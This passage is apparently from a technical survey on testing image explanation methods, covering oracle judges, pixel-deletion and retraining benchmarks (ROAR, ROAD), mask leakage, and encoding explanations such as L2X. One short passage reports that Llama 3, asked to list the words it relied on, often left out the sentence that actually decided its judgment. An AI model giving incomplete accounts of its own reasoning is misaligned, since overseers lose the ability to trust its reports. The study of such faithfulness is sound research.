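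FID is harder to defend. Its features came from a network of the same design as the one the gradient method had attacked, instead of the usual Inception network. Attacks work by shifting such features, which may be why nearly invisible changes to faces got an FID as bad as 206. Hvilshøj and colleagues were testing the scores, so their numbers are best read as evidence about the scores rather than as a ranking of the methods.

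### The oracle's dilemma

Väth and colleagues adopt Freiesleben's criterion, in which a boundary-crossing image is adversarial if it doesn't really belong to its new class. The oracle stands in for a person who could check this. But suppose a smile classifier relies on a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Removing the tag flips the prediction, although the person in the photograph is still smiling. The criterion classes this image as adversarial, but someone investigating the classifier needs to see it because it reveals the reliance on the tag.

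The earlier example with two cues shows how much depends on the oracle. The explained classifier there uses only the background, which matches the shape in 90% of images. Now add to explainers A and B a third, C, which changes neither background nor shape but adds a faint pattern that exploits a weakness of the classifier. All three have a flip rate of 100%, and their oracle scores would be:

| Explainer | Oracle uses shape | Oracle uses background | Oracle uses background and has the same weakness |
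|---|---|---|---|
| A: background | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| B: background and shape | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C: faint pattern | 10% | 0% | 100% |

An oracle that uses shape rejects the faithful explanation as often as the adversarial one. The 10% comes from images where shape and background already disagreed. An oracle that shares the classifier's weakness accepts everything. Only an oracle that uses the classifier's cue but lacks its weakness separates A from C. No oracle in the table penalizes B for its unnecessary change of shape.

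Väth and colleagues found this problem on ImageNet. They used diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to turn 300 photographs into related classes, such as cheetahs into leopards. For ConvNeXt, a large and accurate classifier, 95% of the images reached the intended class, but four other trained classifiers, used as oracles, assigned only 28% to 54% of them to that class. For a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes, 84% reached the intended class and the oracles accepted 66% to 76%.

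They argue that the low oracle figures shouldn't count against the explanation method, because most of the classifiers rely on features that aren't truly important to the class and the images reveal this. That may be right, but the same figures would appear if ConvNeXt mostly used sensible features and the method had found one of its quirks, so an oracle can't distinguish a bad classifier from a bad explanation.

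The oracles accepted the robust classifier's images most often, but those images had the worst LPIPS and the second-worst FID of all the classifiers, so relying on these two scores would have been misleading.

A good oracle score can also be unrelated to the classifier being explained. The method in this experiment uses gradients from a separate robust classifier to keep its changes meaningful. When Väth and colleagues applied it to an untrained network with random weights, the network never assigned an image to the intended class, but the oracles still assigned 14% to 23% of the images to it. Without the robust classifier's gradients, that fell to between 0% and 4%. For ConvNeXt, removing those gradients lowered the oracles' rate to between 1% and 20%, while ConvNeXt itself still assigned 83% of the images to the intended class.

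Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every image that the explained classifier doesn't put in the intended class. This would remove all the images made for the random network, but it wouldn't show how much of a successful image came from the helper.

### A distilled copy as the judge

A better judge would use the explained classifier's cues without sharing its quirks. A distilled copy might do this. If the classifier relies on a copyright tag, a good copy should too. The test with a distilled copy in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, mentioned earlier, gives the non-adversarial rate:

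non-adversarial rate = (flips that also flip the copy) / (all flips)

The paper compares its method, the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE), with ACE, DiME and a faster version of DiME. Each cell below gives the flip rate, then the non-adversarial rate. For the last two rows, the researchers had added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling.

| Task and classifier | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
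|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, ResNet-18 | 99.0 / 98.0 | 100 / 91.0 | 100 / 78.0 | 81.0 / 92.6 |
| Blond hair, ResNet-18 | 51.0 / 80.4 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 91.0 / 97.8 |
| Smiles with tag, ResNet-18 | 34.0 / 55.9 | 88.5 / 12.4 | 57.5 / 14.8 | 94.0 / 100 |
| Smiles with tag, vision transformer | 59.0 / 54.6 | 90.0 / 15.6 | 75.0 / 10.7 | 66.5 / 63.9 |

With the tag present, DiME and SCE had similar flip rates (88.5% and 94%) but differed widely in how often they flipped both networks. Only 12.4% of DiME's flips carried over to the copy, so about 11% of its attempts flipped both, compared with 94% for SCE.

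Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate also helps when a method rarely succeeds. On ordinary smiles, SCE has a better non-adversarial rate than DiME but flips fewer images, so it flipped both networks in 75% of attempts, compared with 91% for DiME and 97% for ACE.

The test probably favours SCE. Before making any images, SCE distils the explained classifier into a smoother copy. It then follows that copy's gradients until the original classifier's prediction flips. Its changes therefore affect a distilled copy, and the test evaluates them with another distilled copy. The other three methods lack this advantage because they follow the original classifier's gradients.

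That can't be the whole explanation, because ACE beat SCE on ordinary smiles. Also, an ablation on simple pictures of squares kept SCE's distilled copy but removed the diffusion model that keeps its images realistic. SCE's non-adversarial rate fell from 96.1% to 41.4%, so searching on a copy doesn't guarantee a pass. The reverse ablation, without the copy, flipped only 2% of images, too few to judge. A fairer comparison would let every method search on a distilled copy, or use judges with several different architectures.

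A low rate can also mean that the copy matches the original poorly, as Stanton and colleagues' student networks often did, so an evaluator should report how often the two agree on real photographs. A high rate doesn't mean that people can see the change. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments suggest that networks trained on the same data can learn the same features even when those features mean nothing to people.

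### Passing the image through unchanged

Many methods redraw the whole picture, and redrawing alone can change a prediction. The control is to run the image through the generator with no change requested, giving a copy x⁰, and count how often the class changes anyway:

null flip rate = (1/n) · Σ 1[F(x⁰ᵢ) ≠ F(xᵢ)]

Researchers who build causal image generators call the underlying requirement "composition", meaning that a null edit, which sets everything to its existing value, should leave the image unchanged. If a null edit flipped the classifier's label to "eyeglasses" on 10% of bare faces, a 90% flip rate for added glasses would include some flips that the glasses didn't cause. This check would take almost no extra work with ExplainGAN's reconstructions.

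Distances need the same baseline. In the ImageNet experiment without borrowed gradients, the average LPIPS was about 0.25 for ConvNeXt and 0.22 for the random network. The random network's images aren't quite null edits, since its meaningless gradients still change the pixels. Even so, most of the measured distance seems to have come from redrawing, and very little from anything ConvNeXt had learned.

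Chowdhury and colleagues build the idea into training by penalizing their generator when a plain reconstruction gets a different prediction from the original. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, use a related test called reversibility. They make an edit, undo it, and measure how far the result is from the original image. Their generators simulate changes to a person or a scan rather than explain a classifier, but the test would work for explanations too.

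They pair it with a measure much like the Label Variation Score, which tracks how an edit affects a classifier for each attribute. On CelebA-HQ, one earlier method's smile edits raised the smile classifier's score by 12.9 points and the "male" score by 3.0. Their own method raised the smile score by 13.1 and lowered the "male" score by 1.5. They need both measures because a tiny change, or none at all, is easy to undo. For the same reason, a null edit can't detect adversarial changes. An attack that adds its pattern directly to the pixels uses no generator, so it passes the null-edit test automatically.

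### Recent practice

Chowdhury and colleagues add a test of their own, which is to blur each transformed image slightly and see whether it keeps its new class. Blurring should destroy a faint pattern and leave a redrawn digit intact. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats the decision boundary as a mirror and moves an image's internal features straight towards it. They report results just past the boundary ("first crossing") and at the mirror image on the far side ("full reflection"). These are the figures for MNIST:

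| Method | Flip rate | Flip rate after blur | Pixel distance | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 2% | 15% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.96 |
| CEM | 3% | 16% | 0.32 | 0.06 | 2.71 |
| PGD attack | 100% | 74% | 0.42 | 0.31 | 15.62 |
| ExpGAN | 100% | 61% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 26.22 |
| C3LT | 100% | 79% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 8.95 |
| Mirror-CFE, first crossing | 100% | 99% | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.25 |
| Mirror-CFE, full reflection | 100% | 99% | 0.26 | 0.33 | 3.20 |

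The best pixel distance, LPIPS and FID scores all come from methods that flipped only 2% or 3% of the digits. Mirror-CFE also has a trade-off, because going from first crossing to full reflection makes the change more visible but roughly doubles the LPIPS without flipping any more images. Chowdhury and colleagues write that most of their first-crossing examples on Fashion-MNIST look adversarial, and that the images stop looking adversarial as they approach full reflection.

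ExpGAN appears to be ExplainGAN, since its reference gives that paper's title, though with different authors. If so, ExplainGAN's images crossed the boundary every time but were less likely than the PGD attack's to stay across it after blurring. Chowdhury and colleagues add that ExplainGAN's images look like the target class but don't resemble their originals.

The blur test is doubtful. REVISE and CEM have higher flip rates after blurring than before, so blurring alone must push some digits into the new class, and the test needs blurred originals as a control. Adversarial images can also survive blurring. On blood cells, images made by the PGD attack kept their new class 99% of the time after blurring. So did Mirror-CFE's first-crossing images on blood cells and Fashion-MNIST, which include the ones labelled adversarial in its paper.

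Qiao and colleagues report flip rate, COUT, LPIPS, FID, sFID and two other similarity measures. Their method, CECAS, penalises changes to features that correlate with the label but don't cause it. As they strengthened the penalty, both flip rate and COUT fell, and they infer that many of the earlier flips relied on spurious shortcuts. This suggests the classifier uses those shortcuts. Suppressing them gives cleaner images but also hides part of what the classifier responds to.

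They also use GPT-4o, a vision-language model, to score each set of images from 1 to 10 on whether the change is convincing, whether irrelevant regions stayed the same, how close the images are to the originals, and how real they look. CECAS came first on seven of eight datasets. On CelebA-HQ smiles, it averaged 8.55, against 8.19 for ACE and 6.18 for DiME.

The instructions to GPT-4o describe the attribute, such as smiling, but include no questions about the classifier being explained. GPT-4o is therefore another oracle, with broader knowledge than most but the same dilemma. If a smile classifier relied on a copyright tag, GPT-4o would presumably rate an image that removed the tag but left the smile unchanged as unconvincing. Its ratings are closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility than to faithfulness.

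Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, instead judge images only by whether the class changes and how close the image is to the original. They avoid generators because using one would mean explaining one black box with another. For a brain scan classified as healthy, they find the most similar scan classified as diseased and identify the pixels that were enough for that classification. They then shift a small patch of the healthy scan towards those pixel values until its class changes.

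An adversarial example could meet both of Kelly and colleagues' criteria. They accept that a medically meaningless change may flip the classification, because they want to audit the classifier. If altering a meaningless patch changes the output from "no tumour" to "tumour", the auditor has found a fault. A doctor who wants to know which features the classifier uses to identify a tumour would learn much less from the same image.

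## What do tests that remove pixels show, and how can a mask give away the answer?

Researchers tested attribution maps for retained information before substitutability was introduced. They delete the pixels that a map marks as important and check how the classifier's output changes. If the map for a man in glasses highlights the frames, covering them with noise should make the classifier less confident that he is wearing glasses.

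### Deleting the highlighted pixels

The simplest version, pixel flipping, works on black-and-white digits. The evaluator flips the most important pixel, records the classifier's score, and moves on to the next pixel. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this to colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by importance, and replaced them one after another with random colours. Their score is the area over the perturbation curve:

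AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · ⟨Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]⟩

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the photograph after k replacements, with k running from 0 to L, and f is the classifier's score for the class it originally predicted. The angle brackets mean an average over all photographs. A large AOPC means the score fell early.

One test replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 photographs from each of three collections, using maps of each square's importance to the classifier to set the order. The best maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the final score back through the network and divides it among the inputs. Maps made from the classifier's gradients did worse on one collection than a random ordering of the squares. The random ordering is an essential control because any damage to a photograph tends to lower the score.

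Insertion and deletion are close relatives of this test. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, describe both. Deletion replaces the most important pixels with a very blurred version of the photograph instead of noise, which avoids adding sharp edges. Insertion starts from the blurred version and restores the most important pixels first. The insertion score is the area under the confidence curve:

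insertion = (1/2T) · ⟨Σₜ [f(x₍ₜ₎) + f(x₍ₜ₊₁₎)]⟩

where x₍ₜ₎ is the image after t of T steps. A good map has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

Insertion tests whether the highlighted pixels are enough for the classifier to reach its decision, and deletion tests whether it can still reach that decision without them. Jiang's team divided ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets that kept at least 90% of the classifier's confidence. Depending on the network, they found an average of about 7 to 13 such sets per photograph, each with about 6 to 9 patches. A map that highlights only one of these sets can score well on insertion and badly on deletion, because deleting that set may leave another intact.

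### ExplainGAN's masks as attribution maps

Samangouei and colleagues adapted the AOPC to test ExplainGAN's masks. They deleted whole segments, because changing single pixels might flip the class without meaning anything to a person. For each method, they:

1. Rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1.
2. Kept the parts above a threshold of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and split them into segments.
3. Ranked the segments by their average map value.
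4. Replaced the segments with random noise, one at a time, for ten steps.

The area over the segment perturbation curve has the same form as before:

AOSPC = (1/(K + 1)) · ⟨Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)]⟩

with K = 10 and x⁽ᵏ⁾ now the image after k segments. The table compares ExplainGAN with LRP, with occlusion (which covers each part of the image in turn and records the effect) and with Grad-CAM (which uses activations and gradients from a late layer of the network). Higher is better.

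| Dataset and threshold | ExplainGAN | Occlusion | LRP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.5 | 2622 | 2099 | 1736 | 17.2 |
| MNIST, 0.7 | 2083 | 1946 | 1478 | 8 |
| MNIST, 0.9 | 1474 | 1486 | 244 | – |
| Ultrasound, 0.5 | 1167 | 1215 | 700 | – |
| Ultrasound, 0.7 | 542 | 539 | 511 | 70 |
| Ultrasound, 0.9 | 374 | 142 | 71 | 432 |

ExplainGAN came first in three of the six comparisons and second in the other three. These rankings include two gradient methods that the table leaves out. Samangouei and colleagues fairly conclude that it performs on par with other methods, which is a good result for a system that wasn't designed to rank pixels.

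The numbers are hard to interpret beyond that. An average fall in probability can't exceed 1, so f must be some unscaled score, or the totals must be sums over many images. Samek's team replaced squares of a fixed size, but here the segments come from the maps, so ten steps destroy more of the image when a map has large segments. The scores for ExplainGAN and occlusion both fall as the threshold rises and the segments presumably shrink, so the test may partly measure segment size. It also has no random ordering for comparison.

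The test uses the mask but not the transformed image. It can support the claim that ExplainGAN changes a part of the image that matters to the classifier, but it can't show whether what ExplainGAN draws there is right.

### A damaged photograph is an unfamiliar one

If a classifier becomes less confident that a person is wearing glasses when a patch of coloured noise covers their eyes, the patch may have removed the evidence for glasses. But the classifier was trained on ordinary photographs, so its output may just be unpredictable for an image unlike any in its training set.

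In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested an ImageNet classifier that was right 76.68% of the time on intact photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original classifier couldn't use it.

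How much accuracy a classifier loses when pixels are removed also depends on its design. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that removed a random half of each ImageNet photograph. One transformer, a network that relates all parts of an image to one another, kept 70% accuracy, while a standard convolutional network fell to 0.1%. A deletion curve for the convolutional network would fall sharply whichever pixels the map highlighted.

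*Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) measures accuracy in two separate runs, one deleting the most important pixels first and the other the least important. Both runs delete the same number of pixels, so the gap between their accuracy curves is less sensitive to the damage deletion does to the image than either curve alone. The gap still depends on that damage if the two runs leave differently shaped holes.

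### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker's team proposed a more thorough solution, RemOve And Retrain, or ROAR. Substitutability also works by retraining, but there a high accuracy is good, and in ROAR a low one is. The steps are:

1. Use the attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
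4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
5. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

Removing the pixels that a map ranks highest should lower accuracy more when the map is better. The test covered 18 attribution methods on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). The two controls were a random ranking and a Sobel filter that finds edges, neither of which uses the classifier.

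They also ran the reverse test, keeping the pixels ranked highest and replacing the rest. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies when 10% of the original pixels remain:

| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Sobel edges | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 71.0 |
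| SmoothGrad-Squared, using gradients | 11.1 | 63.3 |

Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, three popular ways to trace a decision back to pixels, all did worse than random on the removal test. SmoothGrad-Squared, which adds noise to the image 15 times and averages the squared gradients, did far better. VarGrad, a similar method, reached 10.4%.

A good map should score low in the first column and high in the second, but Guided Backprop is the worst in the table at removing information and the best at keeping it. SmoothGrad-Squared is the best at removing it, but the pixels it ranks highest are no more useful to a new network than a random 10%. Hooker and colleagues consider the keeping test a poor way to tell methods apart because the scores are close together. Alternatively, something besides the pixel values may affect both columns.

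### What retraining changes

Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but the network being scored is no longer the one the map explains. Hooker's team acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original classifier as well.

The two-cue example shows how that can fail. The classifier being explained checks only whether the background is blue and is right 90% of the time, while a network retrained on intact images learns the shape and is always right. Suppose the evaluator paints the highlighted pixels grey, and grey affects predictions only because it isn't blue.

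| What the map highlights | Accuracy of the explained classifier | Accuracy of a retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| The background | 50% | 100% |
| A fixed box that covers the object | 90% | 90% |
| The object, along its exact outline | 90% | 100% |

Only the map in the first row is faithful. When the background is removed, the explained classifier's accuracy falls to chance, as it should. ROAR gives that map the worst possible result because the new network uses the shape instead. ROAR gives the box a better result, even though the box covers something the explained classifier never uses.

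Hooker's team support retraining with a demonstration that has the same ambiguity. They made artificial data in which each example is a list of 16 numbers. All 16 contain a shared noise term, and only four also contain the quantity that determines the label. They removed the numbers in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until all 12 were gone, which they present as the correct result.

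It is the right answer about label information. But the model in this demonstration is a least-squares fit, which generally gives weight to the 12 uninformative numbers because they help cancel the shared noise. Its decisions therefore depend on those numbers, and the quick fall without retraining accurately reflects that dependence.

Redundancy also limits these tests, because if two parts of a photograph carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. ROAR therefore measures accuracy at several levels of removal to check for a sudden drop.

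### How a hole can give away the answer

In the last row of the table, the evaluator has painted every pixel of the object grey, but the retrained network still classifies every image correctly. The grey area has the same shape as the object, a disc or a square, so the network identifies the class from its shape. Because accuracy doesn't drop, a map that found the object perfectly looks useless on this test.

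Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give a similar example, in which the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. Deleting the object leaves a hole on the same side. They separate the two sources of information with an identity:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. C is the class, x′ is the altered image, and M is the mask that marks the removed pixels. The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The right side combines the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, the information in the mask, and a correction for what the mask would add if the altered image were already known.

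For the disc and the square, the mask completely reveals the class, which is one bit. The remaining pixels add nothing, and the correction is zero because the hole is visible in the altered image, so the sum is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With the fixed box, the hole is always the same, so the mask contributes nothing and only the 0.53 bits in the background remain.

To see how much real masks reveal, Rong's team trained a network on CIFAR-10 masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy with one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures. A small network could also identify the filled-in pixels almost perfectly, so the masks were easy to recover from the altered pictures.

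This proves that a retrained network could get most of its accuracy from the mask. It doesn't prove that the network does so, because a map of important pixels often traces the object's outline, and the remaining pixels may carry much of the same information. Leakage would still explain the odd pattern in the ImageNet table. If Guided Backprop's masks outline the objects, a new network can recognise the objects whether the evaluator removes the highlighted pixels or keeps them.

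### Filling the hole less visibly

In their test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), Rong's team replaced the single fill colour with values that blend in. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four that share a side and 1/12 for each of the four diagonals. If neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves for all the missing pixels together. Adding a little random noise stops a network from detecting the averaging.

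They then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first, and checked whether the two rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Single fill colour | Blended fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
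| Most important first vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a single fill colour, a method's rank under one removal order did not predict its rank under the other. One variant of Integrated Gradients was the best of four in one order and the worst in the other. Blending eliminated much of this conflict. With blending, retraining also had almost no effect on the ranking, so ROAD omits it and takes 33 seconds per method, compared with 3,903 for ROAR.

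Avoiding retraining saves time, but for anyone who wants to know about a particular classifier, the greater benefit is that the score again comes from the classifier that the map explains. Agreement between tests doesn't prove they are right, since both could share a bias.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD both persistently favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found the same effect on CIFAR-10. The maps from its own method did slightly worse on ROAR than the smoother maps from two methods, and the gap closed once the researchers smoothed their own. With three other methods, they could remove 70% of the pixels before accuracy fell at all.

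A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are similar, with a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10. Removing scattered pixels leaves most of the information in their neighbours, and ROAD's fill restores some of what was removed. Removing the pixels a blurry map highlights takes out a whole region at once. Hooker's team noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, so some of those methods' huge advantage may have come from the shape of their maps.

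Blending also works only where neighbours predict each other. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that this restricts ROAD to images.

### Explanations that learn a code

The leaks described so far are accidental, but some explanation methods learn to leak the class through the mask because their training rewards it. L2X, for example, trains two networks together. A selector takes the whole image and picks a few pixels, and a predictor predicts the class from those pixels alone.

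In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani et al., 2021), L2X selected a single pixel from each MNIST digit, and the predictor, given only that pixel, named the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's value cannot distinguish ten digits, and the selected pixels were often black background. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position. A pixel in one corner could mean "three", for example, and a 784-pixel image has more than enough positions to encode ten digits.

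Retraining doesn't expose this, because a new network trained on the selected pixels can learn the same code. Jethani's team therefore train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on images in which a coin toss decides whether to hide each pixel:

maximise E[log q(y | m(x, r))], where each rᵢ is 0 or 1 with equal probability

Here m(x, r) is the image x with the pixels marked 0 in r hidden, and q is the probability that the evaluator gives to the true label y. Since the hidden positions are random, they reveal nothing about the class, and the evaluator has to use the pixel values. These are the MNIST results for four methods that select pixels:

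| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy drops to about what always guessing the same digit would give. REAL-X, which Jethani's team propose, loses much less. It has an advantage in this test because its predictor, like the evaluator, is trained on images with randomly hidden pixels. BASE-X is a control that is trained in the same way as REAL-X, except that its two networks are trained together.

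On chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, the accuracies for L2X and BASE-X fell from about 75% to between 51% and 54%, close to chance. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X averaged a rank of 1.08, and the next best method averaged 2.29. This is useful evidence from outside the test, but radiologists judge what would help a radiologist, and the network may need different information.

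EVAL-X reintroduces a mild form of the unfamiliar-image problem. It trains on digits with about half the pixels visible, so an image with one visible pixel is very different from its training images. This hardly matters for L2X's black pixels, which contain almost no information, but it could cause EVAL-X to score a short, correct explanation too low.

EVAL-X can also miss explanations that signal the answer. Working with text, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, took the prediction model's answer and chose words that usually go with it, without examining how the model used those words. These explanations, 10 to 100 words long, scored well enough on EVAL-X to avoid detection. The words predict the label when read normally, so an evaluator trained on random masks scores them well.

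### A definition of encoding

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if its choice of inputs helps to predict the label even when the values of those inputs are known. In symbols, the label y depends on Eᵥ given xᵥ, where xᵥ is the values of a set of inputs v, and Eᵥ is 1 if the explanation chose that set and 0 otherwise.

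One example uses three coins, a, b and c. If c is heads, the label copies a, and if c is tails, it copies b, with a 10% chance of error either way. An explanation shows a when c is heads and b when c is tails, but never shows c.

Suppose the explanation shows that a is heads. A reader who knows only that a is heads should put the chance that the label is heads at 70%, because half the time the label ignores a. A reader who also knows that the explanation chose a can infer that c was heads, and should put the chance at 90%. The extra 20 points come only from knowing that the explanation chose a, because c determined that choice and the explanation hides c.

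ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score. If the evaluator removes a when c is heads, the remaining coins predict the label no better than chance. EVAL-X does better, because Puli's team prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding. But when an explanation may show only one input, that best score can be out of reach, and an encoding explanation can then beat an honest one. They correct for this by subtracting a penalty:

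STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · φ

where φ is the average information that the choice adds about the label once the values are known. They set α to 20.

The three scores were tested on images made of four patches, with colours on the left and cats or dogs on the right. If the top-left patch is blue, the animal at the top right determines the label, and if it is red, the animal at the bottom right does. Higher is better in every column.

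| What the explanation shows | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom-right animal | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Only the animal that counts | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| A patch whose position signals the label | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

The third explanation hides the colour that decided which animal to show. ROAR can't distinguish it from the complete explanation in the first row, and EVAL-X ranks it above the less useful explanation in the second row, which doesn't encode. Only STRIPE-X ranks it below both. REAL-X, which Jethani's team designed to prevent encoding, produced this third explanation on every image when limited to one patch. It can therefore still encode when it has too little room to show everything.

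The words a language model selects to explain its answer can also give that answer away. Puli's team asked Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended by telling the reader to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

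These scores all use the true label. Puli's team note that an evaluator who wants to explain a model instead of the data should replace the label with the model's output. The same change turns substitutability into a test of agreement.

### Removing less

A more recent test combines several of these repairs. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, start from two simple scores:

Fid⁺ = (1/n) · Σ (1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1[f(xᵢ without the highlighted part) = yᵢ])

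Fid⁻ = (1/n) · Σ (1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − 1[f(only the highlighted part of xᵢ) = yᵢ])

A good map has a high Fid⁺ and a low Fid⁻. When the classifier was unprepared, random maps sometimes scored better than maps that matched the known answer.

F-Fidelity fine-tunes the classifier on images with random parts missing, up to a set share β, so that it gets used to holes that don't reveal the class. It then never removes more than that share during the test. If β is 10% and a map highlights 20% of the image, the evaluator removes a random half of the highlighted pixels. Random removal also breaks up the outline of the hole, and the limit avoids EVAL-X's problem with nearly empty images. The same fine-tuned model works for every attribution method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

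To check F-Fidelity, Zheng's team added increasing amounts of random noise to maps from good attribution methods, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier scores on images, text and time series. This check is more informative than agreement between tests, but it covers only one kind of error. Adding random noise doesn't produce a map that is neat but wrong, such as the box over the object in the two-cue example.

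The fine-tuning also uses the true labels, which could change some of the explained classifier's behavior, especially if a cue it had not used helps predict those labels. Fine-tuning on the classifier's own predictions would reduce that risk.

### How a generator can write in the answer

ExplainGAN's generator raises a similar problem to L2X's selector. It is given the target class of every image it makes, so it could mark each "eyeglasses" image in a way that a new network would learn to detect.

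Such a mark can raise the score if the test images also contain it. ROAR removes pixels from the test images too, so a code in the pattern of holes still works. Substitutability tests the network on real photographs, which lack the mark, so learning it doesn't help. Random masks protect EVAL-X in a similar way, because in both cases the network has to rely on how pixels ordinarily relate to the class.

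Testing on real photographs doesn't protect against a generator that adds something real photographs also contain, like the words that Hsia's team chose. ExplainGAN's training may encourage such additions. Its discriminators compare the generated images with real images that the explained classifier put in the target class. In the two-cue example, the real images classified as "disc" all have blue backgrounds, and 90% of them also contain a disc. A discriminator can learn both patterns, and will tend to reject a square on blue as unusual. Training then favors drawing a disc even though the classifier ignores shape, and a generator that did so would be another explainer B.

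An evaluator could measure this by training a second generator with the same architecture but without the explained classifier. The evaluator would sort the real images by their true labels and leave out the loss term that rewards a change in the classifier's prediction. If the second generator's images were just as substitutable, the classifier would have contributed nothing to the score. The comparison with CycleGAN is close to this test, but CycleGAN has a different architecture, and Samangouei and colleagues' ablations all keep the classifier.

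## How is retained information tested inside a network?

The tests described so far change the picture and check the network's answer. Researchers can also replace the output of one layer inside the network with a version rebuilt from an explanation of what it contains, then run the remaining layers. If the network performs as well as before, the explanation has kept the information the later layers needed.

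An explanation of the eyeglasses classifier might describe a middle layer's output as "thin frames, some glare, no beard". The evaluator would convert this description back into numbers, insert them at that layer, and check whether the classifier still returned "eyeglasses". Most work of this kind is on language models, which predict the next word of a text. A language model turns words into long lists of numbers, then turns numbers back into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the numbers in the middle activations.

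This test uses the explained network itself, without retraining, so information that only another network could use does not count. Unlike substitutability, it therefore tests for classifier information. The drawback is that the rebuilt activations may be unlike any the network ever produces, and the later layers may then behave as unpredictably as a classifier does on a photograph with many regions removed.

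### Rebuilding a layer from a few features

The explanation is usually a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

Here x is the list of activations, h is a longer list that is mostly zeros, and x̂ is the reconstruction. ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each position in h is a feature, and the matching column of W_D is its direction, the pattern it adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, where the first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* describes, a person or a model names each feature after training by examining the inputs that activate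 it most and noting what they share.

The standard test inserts x̂ in place of x and measures the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

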